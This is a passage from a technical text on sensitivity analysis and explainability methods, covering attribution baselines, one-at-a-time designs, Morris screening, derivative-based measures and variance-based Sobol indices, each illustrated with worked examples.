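| Derivatives at (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Removal from (1, 1, 1), baseline 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, 0 to (1, 1, 1) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers by altering their inputs, used 49 forward passes per image for occlusion, 16 forward and 16 backward passes for integrated gradients, and one of each for multiplying the gradient by the input.

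### The choice of baseline

The baseline in these explanations works much like the reference point in a simulator study, and the choice of either can change the answer. In the Stern example, switching to Nordhaus's rate of time preference lowered the present value of the loss by 186,000 euros when the other parameter was at Stern's value, but by only 50,000 euros when that parameter was at Nordhaus's value.

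The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of an explanation. Suppose a credit score rises by half a point for every thousand euros of income, and an applicant earns 40,000 euros. The applicant's income adds 20 points compared with a baseline of zero income, but subtracts 5 points compared with an average applicant who earns 50,000. Both figures are correct, but a rejected applicant who asks why others got a loan probably wants a comparison with people who did, none of whom has an income of zero.

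With interactions, the baseline values of the other features matter as well. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work this out for the function β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2. Moving x1 away from its baseline b1, with x2 at its baseline b2, changes the output by

(β1 + β12b2)(x1 − b1)

The first factor depends on the baseline of x2, and the second depends on the baseline of x1. In the running example, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if x2 and x3 are both 0, adds 3 if they are both 1, and subtracts 1 if x2 = −1 and x3 = 1.

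The average of each feature is a popular baseline, and Fumagalli and colleagues prove when using it is equivalent to averaging over the whole distribution of the other features. The two are equivalent for all linear functions, and for multilinear functions (linear in each feature when the others are fixed) if the features are independent. The running example is multilinear and has independent features, so its one-at-a-time results at the origin are the correct average effects of the single inputs, although they omit the interactions. The equivalence fails for f = x1²x2. With x1 at its average of 0, x2 has no effect, but x1² averages 1, so the average slope for x2 is 1.

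No fixed baseline suits every case, because a feature that equals its baseline gets an importance of zero. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero importance to black pixels, even when the picture is of a black cat.

Integrated gradients also requires a choice of path. If x1, x2 and x3 change from 0 to 1 one at a time in that order, the amounts attributed to them are 1, 2 and 2. In the reverse order, the amounts for x1, x2 and x3 are 3, 1 and 1. The total is 5 either way. The order also affects the amounts in ablation analysis of hyperparameters, the settings of a training algorithm, where researchers change one configuration into another, one setting at a time. Scholbeck and colleagues call this strikingly similar to one-factor-at-a-time methods, though in ablation analysis the changes accumulate instead of each starting from the reference point.

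Lei You measured how much the path can matter. The method gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and tracks the difference between the classifier's predictions for them. Changing only the path of the reveal raised the total response by nearly 80 percent. Responses on pairs that ended with almost equal predictions grew more than fourfold, while responses that agreed with the final difference barely changed. The extra response therefore came largely from how the classifier treats partly revealed images rather than finished ones.

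### The volume argument

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni published the best-known objection to one-at-a-time designs in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). They offered a geometric proof as a "possibly definitive" argument against such designs.

1. Rescale every input so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations of inputs then fill a cube with sides of length 1, in as many dimensions as there are inputs. The reference point is at the centre.
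2. A one-at-a-time run changes a single input by at most 1/2, so it lies within a distance of 1/2 from the centre.
3. The points within that distance form a sphere that just touches each face of the cube. Every run is therefore inside the sphere or on its surface.
4. The sphere's share of the cube's volume is 0.785 in two dimensions, 0.524 in three and about 0.0025 in ten.
5. With ten inputs, the design therefore leaves more than 99.75 percent of the space unexamined.

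The sphere's share falls because the corners move away from the centre. In ten dimensions a corner is about 1.58 from the centre, while the faces are still 0.5 away. Zonta and colleagues call the sphere's share a "very generous upper bound", since the runs lie only on a cross inside the sphere. *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence* (Puy, Bacon and colleagues, 2025) gives a share of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a global water model with 30 parameters and 4.3 × 10⁻²⁴ for one with 44.

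The premises are sound, but the sphere's small volume is weaker evidence than it seems, because any finite set of runs has zero volume, even a random sample of a million. The 0.0025 is better read as meaning that, of 1,000 combinations drawn uniformly at random from the ten-dimensional cube, only about two or three would fall inside the sphere. One-at-a-time runs are therefore very unlike the typical combination of inputs. Whether that matters depends on how far one can extrapolate from those runs.

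For a linear function of ten inputs, 11 runs determine the output everywhere in the cube, including all 1,024 corners. Saltelli and colleagues accept this exception. It also extends to nonlinear functions without interactions. Such a function is a sum of curves in single inputs, so an analyst can trace each curve with enough points by changing only that input. Nonlinearity requires more runs per input, but only interactions require changing several inputs together.

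One-at-a-time runs can't reveal whether a function has interactions. In the running example, an analyst who has only seen results from around the origin would predict an output of 3 at (1, 1, 1). One extra run there gives 5, which reveals the interactions. But a single check can fail. At (1, 1, −1) the two interaction terms cancel, and the output is 1, the same as it would be without them. Checking several scattered points is much safer.

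Changing two inputs at a time, starting from the origin, would detect the product x1x2 but miss x1x2x3. With ten inputs, there are already 45 pairs to try.

Missed interactions are also a problem in practice. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example with a small probability model of a disease and two tests. Changing the probability of a positive result for either test alone has only a minor effect on the probability of disease, but increasing both together raises it steeply.

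The volume argument also applies only if the analyst wants to know about the whole cube. A rejected applicant may only want to know whether another 5,000 euros of income would have changed the decision. One run of the model is enough to answer that, because the rest of the cube describes other people. But an applicant who could both earn more and pay off a debt needs a run with both changes, since together they may change the decision even if neither does alone. A few such explanations do not add up to a description of the whole model, and the volume argument applies fully when that is the goal.

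### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They took the 20 most-cited articles in each of 19 subject areas, reviewed 324 papers and kept 280. Of these, 34 percent used one-at-a-time methods, 41 percent used global ones, and the remaining 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The abstract separately reports that 42 percent of papers fail to explore the input space properly.

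One-at-a-time designs are adequate for linear models, but only 7 percent of the papers clearly had a linear model, while 61 percent had a nonlinear one. More than 70 percent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10 percent in pharmacology and toxicology. Because the survey covered only highly cited papers that also mentioned uncertainty, it probably makes ordinary practice look better than it is.

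Later surveys of single fields mostly found higher shares. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, models that value flexibility in an investment, such as the option to delay building a power plant. One-at-a-time methods appeared in 66 percent of the papers and two-at-a-time methods in 22 percent, while four papers used global sensitivity analysis. Two-thirds of the papers examined only two to five inputs.

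Puy and colleagues examined 2,942 papers on water modelling. Only 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and 30 percent of those did a technical sensitivity analysis. The papers that studied a simulator's output mostly changed one input at a time, while those that used sensitivity analysis for calibration tended to use global methods.

Studies in health economics often combine changing one input at a time with a probabilistic analysis, which draws many inputs at random together. *Health economic evaluation of health promotion and disease prevention in Germany* found 117 model-based evaluations with a sensitivity analysis. Of these, 87.2 percent changed one input at a time and 47 percent ran a probabilistic analysis; some did both. Saltelli and colleagues noticed the same pairing in medicine and pointed out that researchers could have ranked the inputs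 better with simple scatterplots of output against input. These would have taken little extra work because the random runs already contain the data.

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) gives two good reasons for changing one input at a time. Any change in output must come from the input that moved, at least at that location, and a simulator is less likely to fail near a point where it is known to work. Saltelli and colleagues accept both points but consider the failures useful, because global analyses nearly always expose errors in the model.

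They also mention a less respectable reason, which they credit to Edward Leamer. A global analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results, showing for example that a project could bring either large gains or large losses. Some papers take the lowest and highest outputs from their one-at-a-time runs as the full range of uncertainty. In the running example, with each input between −1 and 1 and the origin as the reference point, this would give a range of −1 to 1, when the true range is −3 to 5.

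## Screening many inputs cheaply

One-at-a-time runs take little computation, but they all start from the same reference point, so they miss how the model behaves elsewhere. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed making the same kind of change from many random points. His paper, *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, deals with deterministic simulators that are too complicated for mathematical analysis and have a moderate to large number of inputs. The aim, which analysts call screening, is to find the inputs with important effects so that the analyst can set the others aside.

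### The Morris method

The analyst first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and restricts it to a few evenly spaced levels. With four levels, these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The analyst also chooses a step Δ, which must be a multiple of the spacing between levels. A common choice for four levels is 2/3, which moves an input between 0 and 2/3 or between 1/3 and 1.

1. Pick a random point on the grid and run the model there.
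2. Move one randomly chosen input by Δ and run the model again. The change in output divided by the change in the input is that input's elementary effect.
3. Without going back, move a second input from the new point, then a third, until every input has moved once. The resulting path is a trajectory.
4. Start again from another random point, until there are r trajectories.

For an upward step, the elementary effect of input i is

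[f(x1, ..., xi + Δ, ..., xd) − f(x1, ..., xi, ..., xd)] / Δ

A trajectory of d + 1 runs yields one elementary effect for each of the d inputs, because every run except the first and last ends one step and starts the next. The 45-run screening of the flood model, which has eight inputs, used five trajectories of nine runs each.

For simplicity, the steps in the running example, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, have size 1 and ignore the grid. One trajectory starts at (0, 1, −1), where f is 0. Raising x3 brings f to 1, so the elementary effect of x3 is 1. Raising x1 then brings f to 3, and raising x2 brings it to 5, so both have an effect of 2. A second trajectory starts at (−1, −1, 1) and raises x1, x2 and x3 in that order, giving effects of −1, 1 and 1. The same change in x1 therefore raises the output by 2 on the first trajectory and lowers it by 1 on the second. One-at-a-time runs around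 the origin would have given an effect of 1 for every input.

### Mean, mean absolute value and spread

Morris summarised each input's elementary effects by their mean and standard deviation. The table gives both for the running example, along with two later measures. The values assume unlimited trajectories, each starting from a point drawn from the input distribution.

| Input | Elementary effect | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation | Mean square |
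|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 + x2 + x2x3 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 3 |
| x2 | 1 + x1 + x1x3 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 3 |
| x3 | 1 + x1x2 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 2 |

The mean is the same for all three inputs. The standard deviations show that every input's effect varies from place to place, more for x1 and x2 than for x3.

Positive and negative effects can also cancel completely. If the running example lacked its first term, the elementary effect of x1 would be x2 + x2x3, which averages to zero. An analyst who looked only at the mean would discard x1, although two of the four remaining terms contain it. In 2007 Francesca Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging the absolute values of the effects instead, and most analysts now rank inputs by this measure, written μ*.

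Positive and negative changes can partly cancel in the average even without an interaction between inputs. The dyke in the flood model can be between 7 and 9 metres high, so four levels and a step of 2/3 of that range allow two moves. With the other inputs at their central values, raising the dyke from 7 to 8.33 metres lowers the annual cost by about 8,200 euros, and raising it from 7.67 to 9 metres increases the cost by about 31,200 euros. The average change is an increase of 11,500 euros, while the average size of the changes, ignoring their sign, is 19,700 euros.

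Francom and Nachtsheim describe three patterns to look for in an input's elementary effects. If the elementary effects are zero everywhere, the input is negligible. If they are the same nonzero number everywhere, the input's effect is linear and additive. If they vary, the input has a nonlinear effect, an interaction or both, and the method can't tell which. For example, with standard normal inputs and very small steps, the elementary effects of x1 have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 both in f = x1², which has no interaction, and in f = 2x1x2, which has one.

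### Average squared derivatives

As the step shrinks, an elementary effect becomes a partial derivative. Ilya Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko proposed averaging the square of this derivative over the input distribution:

νi = the average of (∂f/∂xi)²

This is a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, often shortened to DGSM. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) traces such measures back to the Morris method. Squaring prevents cancellation, as taking absolute values does, but it also gives a useful guarantee. Let Ti be the total effect of input i, meaning its total index multiplied by the output's variance. If the inputs are independent, then

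Ti ≤ Ci × νi

where Ci is a constant that depends only on the distribution of input i. For a standard normal input the constant is 1, and for an input spread uniformly between 0 and 1 it is 1/π², or about 0.10.

*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* proves the bound by applying a Poincaré inequality to the part of f that involves xi. With the other inputs fixed, this part is a function of xi alone that averages zero and has the same slope as f. A Poincaré inequality states that the variance of a function of one variable is at most a constant times its average squared slope. Averaging the result over the other inputs gives the bound.

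In the running example, the values of νi are 3, 3 and 2. The total effects equal these values, because x1 and x2 each appear in three terms of variance 1 and x3 appears in two. The bound is exact here because f is linear in each input when the others are fixed. For the nonlinear function f = x1², the variance is 2 and the bound is 4.

The bound guarantees that an input with a small νi has a small total effect, so the analyst can safely fix it. An input with a large νi may also have a small total effect. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) has a variance of only about 0.00005 when x is standard normal, but its slope is so steep that νi is about 50.

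Transforming the inputs can also make the bound useless. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* gives the example f = x1 + x2 with standard normal inputs, where the bound for each input is exactly half of the variance, which is its true share. If an analyst replaces each input by its percentile, the total indices stay the same but the average squared derivative becomes infinite. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the guarantee to averages that weight some parts of an input's range more than others, which gives analysts more bounds to choose from.

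Two further conditions matter for trained models. First, the function can't have jumps. For a decision tree, νi is zero for every feature, however much the tree relies on it. Second, the distribution can't have gaps. If a feature takes values only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, a function can be flat on both intervals but have a different value on each. A yes-or-no feature is an extreme case. Elementary effects with a large enough step detect both kinds of change.

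### Gradients averaged over data or noise

Machine learning researchers also average derivatives, but they do it to make saliency maps less speckled. The map of a single image is often speckled because a neural network's derivatives can change sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, computes their gradients and averages the results. This is again a plain mean, so positive and negative derivatives can cancel. A later variant squares the gradients before averaging them.

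The squared variant is the same calculation as νi, with a narrow input distribution centred on one image. The guarantee also applies if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the network's output has no jumps. For normal noise with standard deviation s, the constant is s², so when s is 0.1, a pixel's total effect is at most 0.01 times its average squared gradient. This total effect covers only the variance that the noise produces around that image, so a pixel with a small value may still matter for other images, or for larger changes to the same one.

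Averaging squared gradients over a whole data set gives a global measure with the same formula as νi. The guarantee usually doesn't apply, because its proof requires independent inputs and real features tend to depend on one another.

Econometricians use a measure closely related to the Morris mean, called the average marginal effect. They raise one variable by a fixed amount for every real case and average the changes in the prediction. Each step starts from a real case instead of a grid point, so at least one end of it is inside the data.

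### The cost of screening

The Morris method takes r(d + 1) runs. A standard sampling method for estimating all the first-order and total indices takes N(d + 2) runs, where N is the number of random base points. With 1,000 inputs, r = 10 and N = 1,000, the Morris method takes 10,010 runs and the sampling method takes 1,002,000. If one run takes a minute, the screening takes a week and the full analysis takes almost two years.

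For both methods, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so screening saves runs by using an r much smaller than N. Ten elementary effects are often enough to separate a large effect from a negligible one, but too few to estimate either well. The standard error of the mean effect is the standard deviation of the elementary effects divided by √r. With ten trajectories, it is 0.45 for x1 in the running example.

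*A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) describes the usual compromise of screening all the inputs with the Morris method and then computing Sobol indices for those that remain. Some analysts stop after the first stage. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025), for example, uses only elementary effects, to balance interpretability and computing time. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive version that spends extra runs on the inputs with low estimated influence. This seems sensible, because wrongly discarding an input does more harm than keeping an unimportant one for the second stage.

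Without access to derivatives, an analyst has to approximate each one with an extra run, so estimating νi takes about as many runs per point as a Morris trajectory. With backpropagation, averaging a neural network's squared derivatives over 1,000 points takes 1,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. That is about a tenth as many as the 10,010 runs above, though a backward pass takes more computation than a prediction.

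Many trained models don't need screening. A small model can make a million predictions in seconds or minutes, so the analyst can compute the total indices directly. Francom and Nachtsheim make the same point about surrogate models, and see little need for derivative-based measures once an accurate one exists. Screening is most useful for large networks with thousands of features and for slow simulators.

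### A model of metal strength

Francom and Nachtsheim compared several methods on a simulator of the stress in a metal as it deforms. The simulator has ten inputs, so each Morris trajectory takes 11 runs, and their four trajectories took 44. Input 6 had a large mean effect and a large spread, input 3 was fairly high on both, and input 7 had a somewhat high mean.

They then estimated Sobol indices from a surrogate model trained on 1,000 runs. Input 6 alone explained about 70 percent of the variance, input 3 about 10 percent and input 7 about 5 percent. The interaction between inputs 3 and 6 explained another 6 percent, and the one between inputs 6 and 7 another 3 percent. These estimates matched a calculation with two million runs of the simulator itself. The 44 runs had therefore identified the right three inputs, but they couldn't show that input 6 explained about seven times as much variance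 as input 3, or which inputs interacted.

With 200 runs, the derivative-based bound correctly showed that inputs 4 and 8 contribute nothing. For input 6, the bound was 1.6, which is uninformative because a total index is a share of the variance and can't exceed 1.

Francom and Nachtsheim also tried a definitive screening design, which needed fewer runs than the Morris method. This type of plan comes from the statistics of physical experiments and sets each input to a low, middle or high value in a balanced pattern. With 25 runs and a regression, they found the same three inputs and both of the interactions above. A regression on those five terms explained 95 percent of the variability. The design relies on a quadratic formula fitting the simulator reasonably well, which it did here. The Morris method doesn't require this, so it is the safer choice for a simulator that nobody understands yet.

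### Screening trained models

*A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (2022), by van Stein, Raponi and colleagues, reports an early application of the Morris method to a very large trained model, in plant breeding. They simulated 1,000 plants, each with 27,205 genetic markers (positions where the DNA varies between plants). Only 20 of the markers affected a plant's trait value, partly through interactions. They trained a neural network ten times to predict the trait from the markers and applied the Morris method to each resulting network.

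Ten trajectories took 272,060 predictions. Moving markers in groups of 200 reduced this to 1,390, and the results were consistent with the full analysis. All the major peaks in μ* coincided with markers that truly affected the trait, but some of the 20 true markers had low μ* values.

The screening may have missed those markers, or the network may never have learned to use them, and it's hard to tell which. Plants tend to inherit neighbouring markers together, so a network can predict almost as well from a neighbour as from the true marker. A marker that the network doesn't use gets a low value, however much it affects the plant.

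The same work tested many sensitivity methods in two ways. The Morris method gave the most stable results across 24 standard test functions and was among the most accurate at ranking the inputs of random linear functions, some with thousands of inputs. The accuracy result is weak evidence, because in a linear function each input's elementary effect equals its coefficient, so a single trajectory recovers the whole ranking. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) later compared methods on a classifier of handwritten digits, keeping only the 84 pixels that each method ranked highest. Classification was most accurate with the pixels from the Morris method, while the derivative-based measure gave inconsistent results.

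### Morris and SHAP on a simulated patient

In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) screened the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body that researchers also use to produce training data for machine learning. They varied seven inputs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and ventilator settings, and recorded six outputs. They simulated a male and a female body, each in four states of health, and ran 20 trajectories of eight runs for each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,280 runs.

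They also trained a random forest for each output on the 663 runs that passed all their quality checks, and ranked the inputs by SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features. They then compared the three most important inputs for each output under the two methods. Pooled over all settings, the top-three lists shared 17 of 18 inputs. This is substantial agreement, since lists made by randomly choosing three of the seven inputs for each output would share about eight. In the 48 combinations of setting and output, all three inputs matched in 23 and at least two matched in 44.

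Nanini and colleagues nevertheless call SHAP on a surrogate a fundamentally different statistical object from a Morris index. The Morris method changes an input of the simulator and measures the response, whereas the SHAP analysis summarises how a second model, the random forest, associates inputs with predictions over the runs that happened to be available. Some of the agreement in the separate settings was also mechanical, because for three of the six outputs one forest covered all eight settings and SHAP therefore chose the same three inputs in each. Both methods used the same runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

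When a model is trained on Morris runs, testing it on randomly held-out runs can overstate its accuracy. Neighbouring points on a trajectory differ in only one input, so a held-out run nearly always has a close match in the training data. The forest's R² for blood oxygen level fell from 0.95 to 0.87 when Nanini and colleagues held out whole trajectories instead of individual runs.

The Morris results had gaps too. An elementary effect needs two good runs, and only 454 of the 1,120 steps had them. Half of the top-three entries were based on seven or fewer effects out of a possible 20, and nine were based on a single one. Three of the eight settings had no estimate for the oxygen content of the inhaled air. When Nanini and colleagues relaxed the quality check, this input was the most important one for blood oxygen in all three, so a missing value in a screening does not mean that the input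 has no effect.

They had planned to follow up by computing Sobol indices for any leading input whose elementary effects varied a lot, and half of the leading inputs met that condition. The follow-up would have taken 6,144 runs, or 3,584 without the indices for pairs of inputs. Their limit was 1,500 runs, so they didn't carry it out. Screening saves few runs when most of the important inputs still need Sobol indices.

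### Different aims and impossible combinations

Screening a simulator is meant to show which inputs are safe to ignore. This is harder to establish than which few features matter most, which is what people explaining a trained model usually want to know. If an input matters at only 5 percent of starting points, ten independent trajectories will all miss its effect with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Its elementary effects will then all be zero, like those of an irrelevant input. The top of a ranking is usually more reliable. When Nanini and colleagues repeated one setting with a new random sample, the most important input stayed the same for all six outputs, but the full order of the top three inputs stayed the same for only three of them.

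The Morris grid also needs a range for every input. Engineers can usually supply one, but a feature in a data set may have no natural limits. If the incomes of loan applicants run from zero to 5 million euros, a step of 2/3 of the range adds or removes about 3.3 million, and the resulting μ* measures the effect of changes that almost no applicant will experience. The analyst could cut the range at the 5th and 95th percentiles, for example, but different cutoffs may change the ranking of the inputs.

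Even with sensible ranges, the grid can include combinations of values that are unrealistic or impossible. The Pulse simulator rejects any diastolic blood pressure above three quarters of the systolic pressure, so Nanini and colleagues had to lower the diastolic value in some runs, which shortened 9 of the 20 diastolic steps. A trained model usually accepts any numbers, so the problem can go unnoticed. In the plant-breeding study, changing one marker while its neighbours stay fixed gives plants that breeding would rarely produce, so the elementary effects may reveal little about how the network handles real ones.

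## Splitting the output's variance among the inputs

Screening separates the inputs that matter from those that don't, but gives only a rough idea of how much each one matters. A variance-based analysis assigns every input and every interaction a definite share of the output's variance. It splits the function into terms and measures the variance of each. The split described here requires independent inputs.

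### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, began as a way to analyse tables of experimental results. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces it to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie. Suppose a table lists crop yields for every combination of fertiliser and plant variety. The analyst subtracts the overall average from the average for each fertiliser, and does the same for each variety. Whatever these differences don't explain is interaction. Functional ANOVA does the same with a function, averaging over a probability distribution instead of over rows and columns.

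Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) covers statistics that average one function over every possible group of observations. The decomposition makes their variance easy to calculate, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hoeffding decomposition* explains. The inputs to these statistics are interchangeable. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), Sobol' proved a decomposition for functions whose inputs can play different roles, as flow rate and dyke height do.

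With three inputs, the steps are:

1. Average f over all the inputs. This gives the constant f0.
2. Fix x1, average f over the other inputs, and subtract f0. This gives the single-input term f1(x1). Do the same for x2 and x3.
3. Fix x1 and x2, average over x3, and subtract f0, f1 and f2. This gives the interaction term f12(x1, x2). Do the same for the other pairs.
4. Subtract all of these terms from f. The remainder is the three-way interaction f123.

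By construction, the terms add up to the original function:

f = f0 + f1 + f2 + f3 + f12 + f13 + f23 + f123

In the running example, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, fixing x1 and averaging over the other inputs leaves x1, because every other term contains an input with mean zero. Fixing x1 and x2 and averaging over x3 leaves x1 + x2 + x1x2, and subtracting the single-input terms leaves x1x2. The five terms of the formula are therefore the five nonzero terms of the decomposition.

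The terms are not always this easy to identify. If x1 had a mean of 1 instead of 0, averaging x1x2 over x1 with x2 fixed would give x2. The single-input term for x2 would then be 2x2, and only (x1 − 1)x2 would be the interaction between x1 and x2.

The variances add because no two terms are correlated. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. For example, only f12 contains x2, so when the product of f12 and f13 is averaged over x2, f13 is constant and f12 averages to zero, which makes the whole product average to zero. The same is true of every pair of different terms, because at least one input appears in only one of the two. Such terms are called orthogonal. The argument relies on the inputs being independent. Otherwise, fixing x1 and x3 could change the distribution of x2, and f12 might no longer average to zero.

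With no correlations, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

V = V1 + V2 + V3 + V12 + V13 + V23 + V123

For the running example, this is 5 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1.

### First-order and total indices

The first-order index of input i is Si = Vi / V. The total index Ti adds up the variances of all the terms that contain input i, including its interactions, and divides by V. It can also be written as

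Ti = 1 − (variance explained by all the other inputs together) / V

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.6, so interactions account for the other 0.4 of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.6 because they count each interaction more than once. An analyst who can learn the true value of only one input has no reason to prefer any of the three, but one who must fix an input at a constant value should choose x3.

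Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the rule that an input is important if its first-order index is large and unimportant if its total index is small. The converses do not hold. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, gives the example of two inputs that are amounts of two chemical elements. Both may have small first-order indices but a large interaction, which suggests that compounds containing both elements are important.

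Analysts rarely calculate every term, because a function of d inputs has 2^d − 1 terms besides the constant. That is 255 terms for the eight inputs of the flood model and almost 9 trillion for the 43 inputs of the Salmon River simulator. Two indices per input are a practical summary, although they don't show which inputs interact.

Sobol' proved that fixing an input at any value causes a mean squared error of at least its total index Ti, measured as a share of the output's variance. The error can be much larger for some values. In the running example, fixing x3 at c gives an error of 0.4 × (1 + c²), which is 0.4 at c = 0 and 2 at c = 2. The latter is twice the error from replacing the whole function by its average. If the analyst picks the value at random from the input's distribution, the error is less than three times the total index with a probability of at least one half.

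### Partial dependence

A partial dependence curve is the average in step 2 above, so subtracting the overall average prediction from it gives the single-input term exactly. Dividing the variance of the curve by the variance of the predictions gives the first-order index. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) uses the decomposition to calculate SHAP values faster and calls it the "Partial Dependence Decomposition".

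Because of this match, partial dependence misses interactions, just as the first-order index does. Take f = x1x2, with independent inputs that both average zero. For any fixed x1, the average output is x1 times zero, so the curve for x1 is flat, and so is the curve for x2. Both first-order indices are 0. All the variance comes from the interaction, so both total indices are 1. Someone who looked only at the two curves would wrongly conclude that the inputs don't affect the output.

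In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) address this problem by calculating the standard deviation along each case's individual curve and then averaging these values. A rising curve and a falling curve therefore no longer cancel.

They first tested this on y = 0.2x1 − 5x2, with 10x2 added whenever x3 is positive, and all inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The slope for x2 is −5 in half the cases and +5 in the other half, so its partial dependence is flat. Measuring importance by the spread of the partial dependence curve gave 0.116 for x1, 0.003 for x2 and 0.010 for x3, which ranks x1 first, although it is the least important input. The new measure gave 0.116, 2.908 and 2.505, respectively.

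The total indices of x2 and x3 are almost equal, at 0.997 and 0.998, but the new measure ranks x2 higher because it averages the standard deviations of the individual curves. Averaging the curves' variances instead, and dividing by the output's variance, would give exactly the total index. Every curve for x2 has a standard deviation of about 2.9. For x3, the standard deviation is 5 times the absolute value of x2, so it varies from 0 to 5. The variances average 8.33 for both inputs, but the standard deviations have a lower average for x3. Individual curves therefore correspond to the total index in the same way that partial dependence corresponds to the first-order index.

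Palar and colleagues also analysed the bending moment at the base of a wind turbine's tower, using a surrogate model trained on 2,000 simulator runs. Wind speed had the largest effect, and its individual curves had nearly the same shape as their average. The curves for wave height differed much more, and wave height had a stronger effect at large values of the wind direction input. An index alone would not have shown this pattern. The curves require more computation, since each one needs predictions at many values of the feature.

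### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, used partial dependence to measure interactions. Their H-statistic for two features starts from the partial dependence on both features together, written F12 and centred to average zero. Without an interaction, F12 would be the sum of the two single-feature curves F1 and F2. The statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

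H12² = average of (F12 − F1 − F2)² / average of F12²

With independent features, the numerator is V12 and the denominator is V1 + V2 + V12. In the running example, the statistic is 1/3 for x1 and x2 and 0 for the other two pairs. Similar statistics exist for larger groups of features. The one for all three features is V123 divided by the total variance, or 0.2 in this example.

Friedman and Popescu also define a statistic for testing whether one feature interacts with any of the others. It is the variance left after subtracting that feature's partial dependence curve and the partial dependence on all the other features from the model, divided by the variance of the predictions. With independent features, this equals the total index minus the first-order index, so its values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as in the last column of the table.

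The pairwise H-statistic can be high for an interaction that hardly matters, because it divides by the variance of the pair's joint effect and not by the variance of the whole model. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports an example in which a sum of many small decision trees was trained on data from a Friedman function where only x1 and x2 interact. The H-statistic missed that interaction and was highest for x8 with x9 and for x7 with x10, although none of these four features affects the target.

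The denominator probably explains this. According to the indices that Palar and colleagues list for essentially the same function, x1 and x2 together explain about 47 percent of the variance, including 7.6 percent from their interaction. H12² should therefore be about 0.16. If the trained model has fitted a little noise in x8 and x9, mostly as an interaction, H² for that pair can be 0.8 or more even though the pair explains a tiny share of the variance. Friedman and Popescu anticipated the problem and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model when looking only for influential interactions. With independent features, the pairwise statistic then becomes V12 / V, the Sobol index for the pair.

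They also proposed a check for interactions that arise by chance. The analyst fits a model without interactions, shuffles its errors among the cases and adds them to the model's predictions. This produces an artificial data set with no true interactions. The analyst then trains the full model on many such data sets and calculates the H-statistic for each. If the H-statistic from the real data is well above these values, it is unlikely to be noise.

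### Estimating the indices with two matrices

Few real models have a formula simple enough for exact calculation. Sobol' considered the definition of the indices fairly obvious and thought the real breakthrough was an algorithm that estimates them from model runs alone. The usual version today works as follows:

1. Draw N random points from the input distribution and store them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per input. Draw another N points and store them as B.
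2. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Call the result ABi.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and all the mixed matrices. This takes N(d + 2) runs.
4. Estimate the variance V from the outputs for A and B.
5. For the total index, average (f(A) − f(ABi))² over the rows and divide by 2V.
6. For the first-order index, average f(B) × (f(ABi) − f(A)) over the rows and divide by V.

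Step 5 works because the matching rows of A and ABi differ only in input i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, so the calculation gives the average variance that remains once every other input is known. Each pair of rows changes one input from a random starting point, as in the Morris method. In step 6, the matching rows of B and ABi share only input i, so any correlation between their outputs must come from that input.

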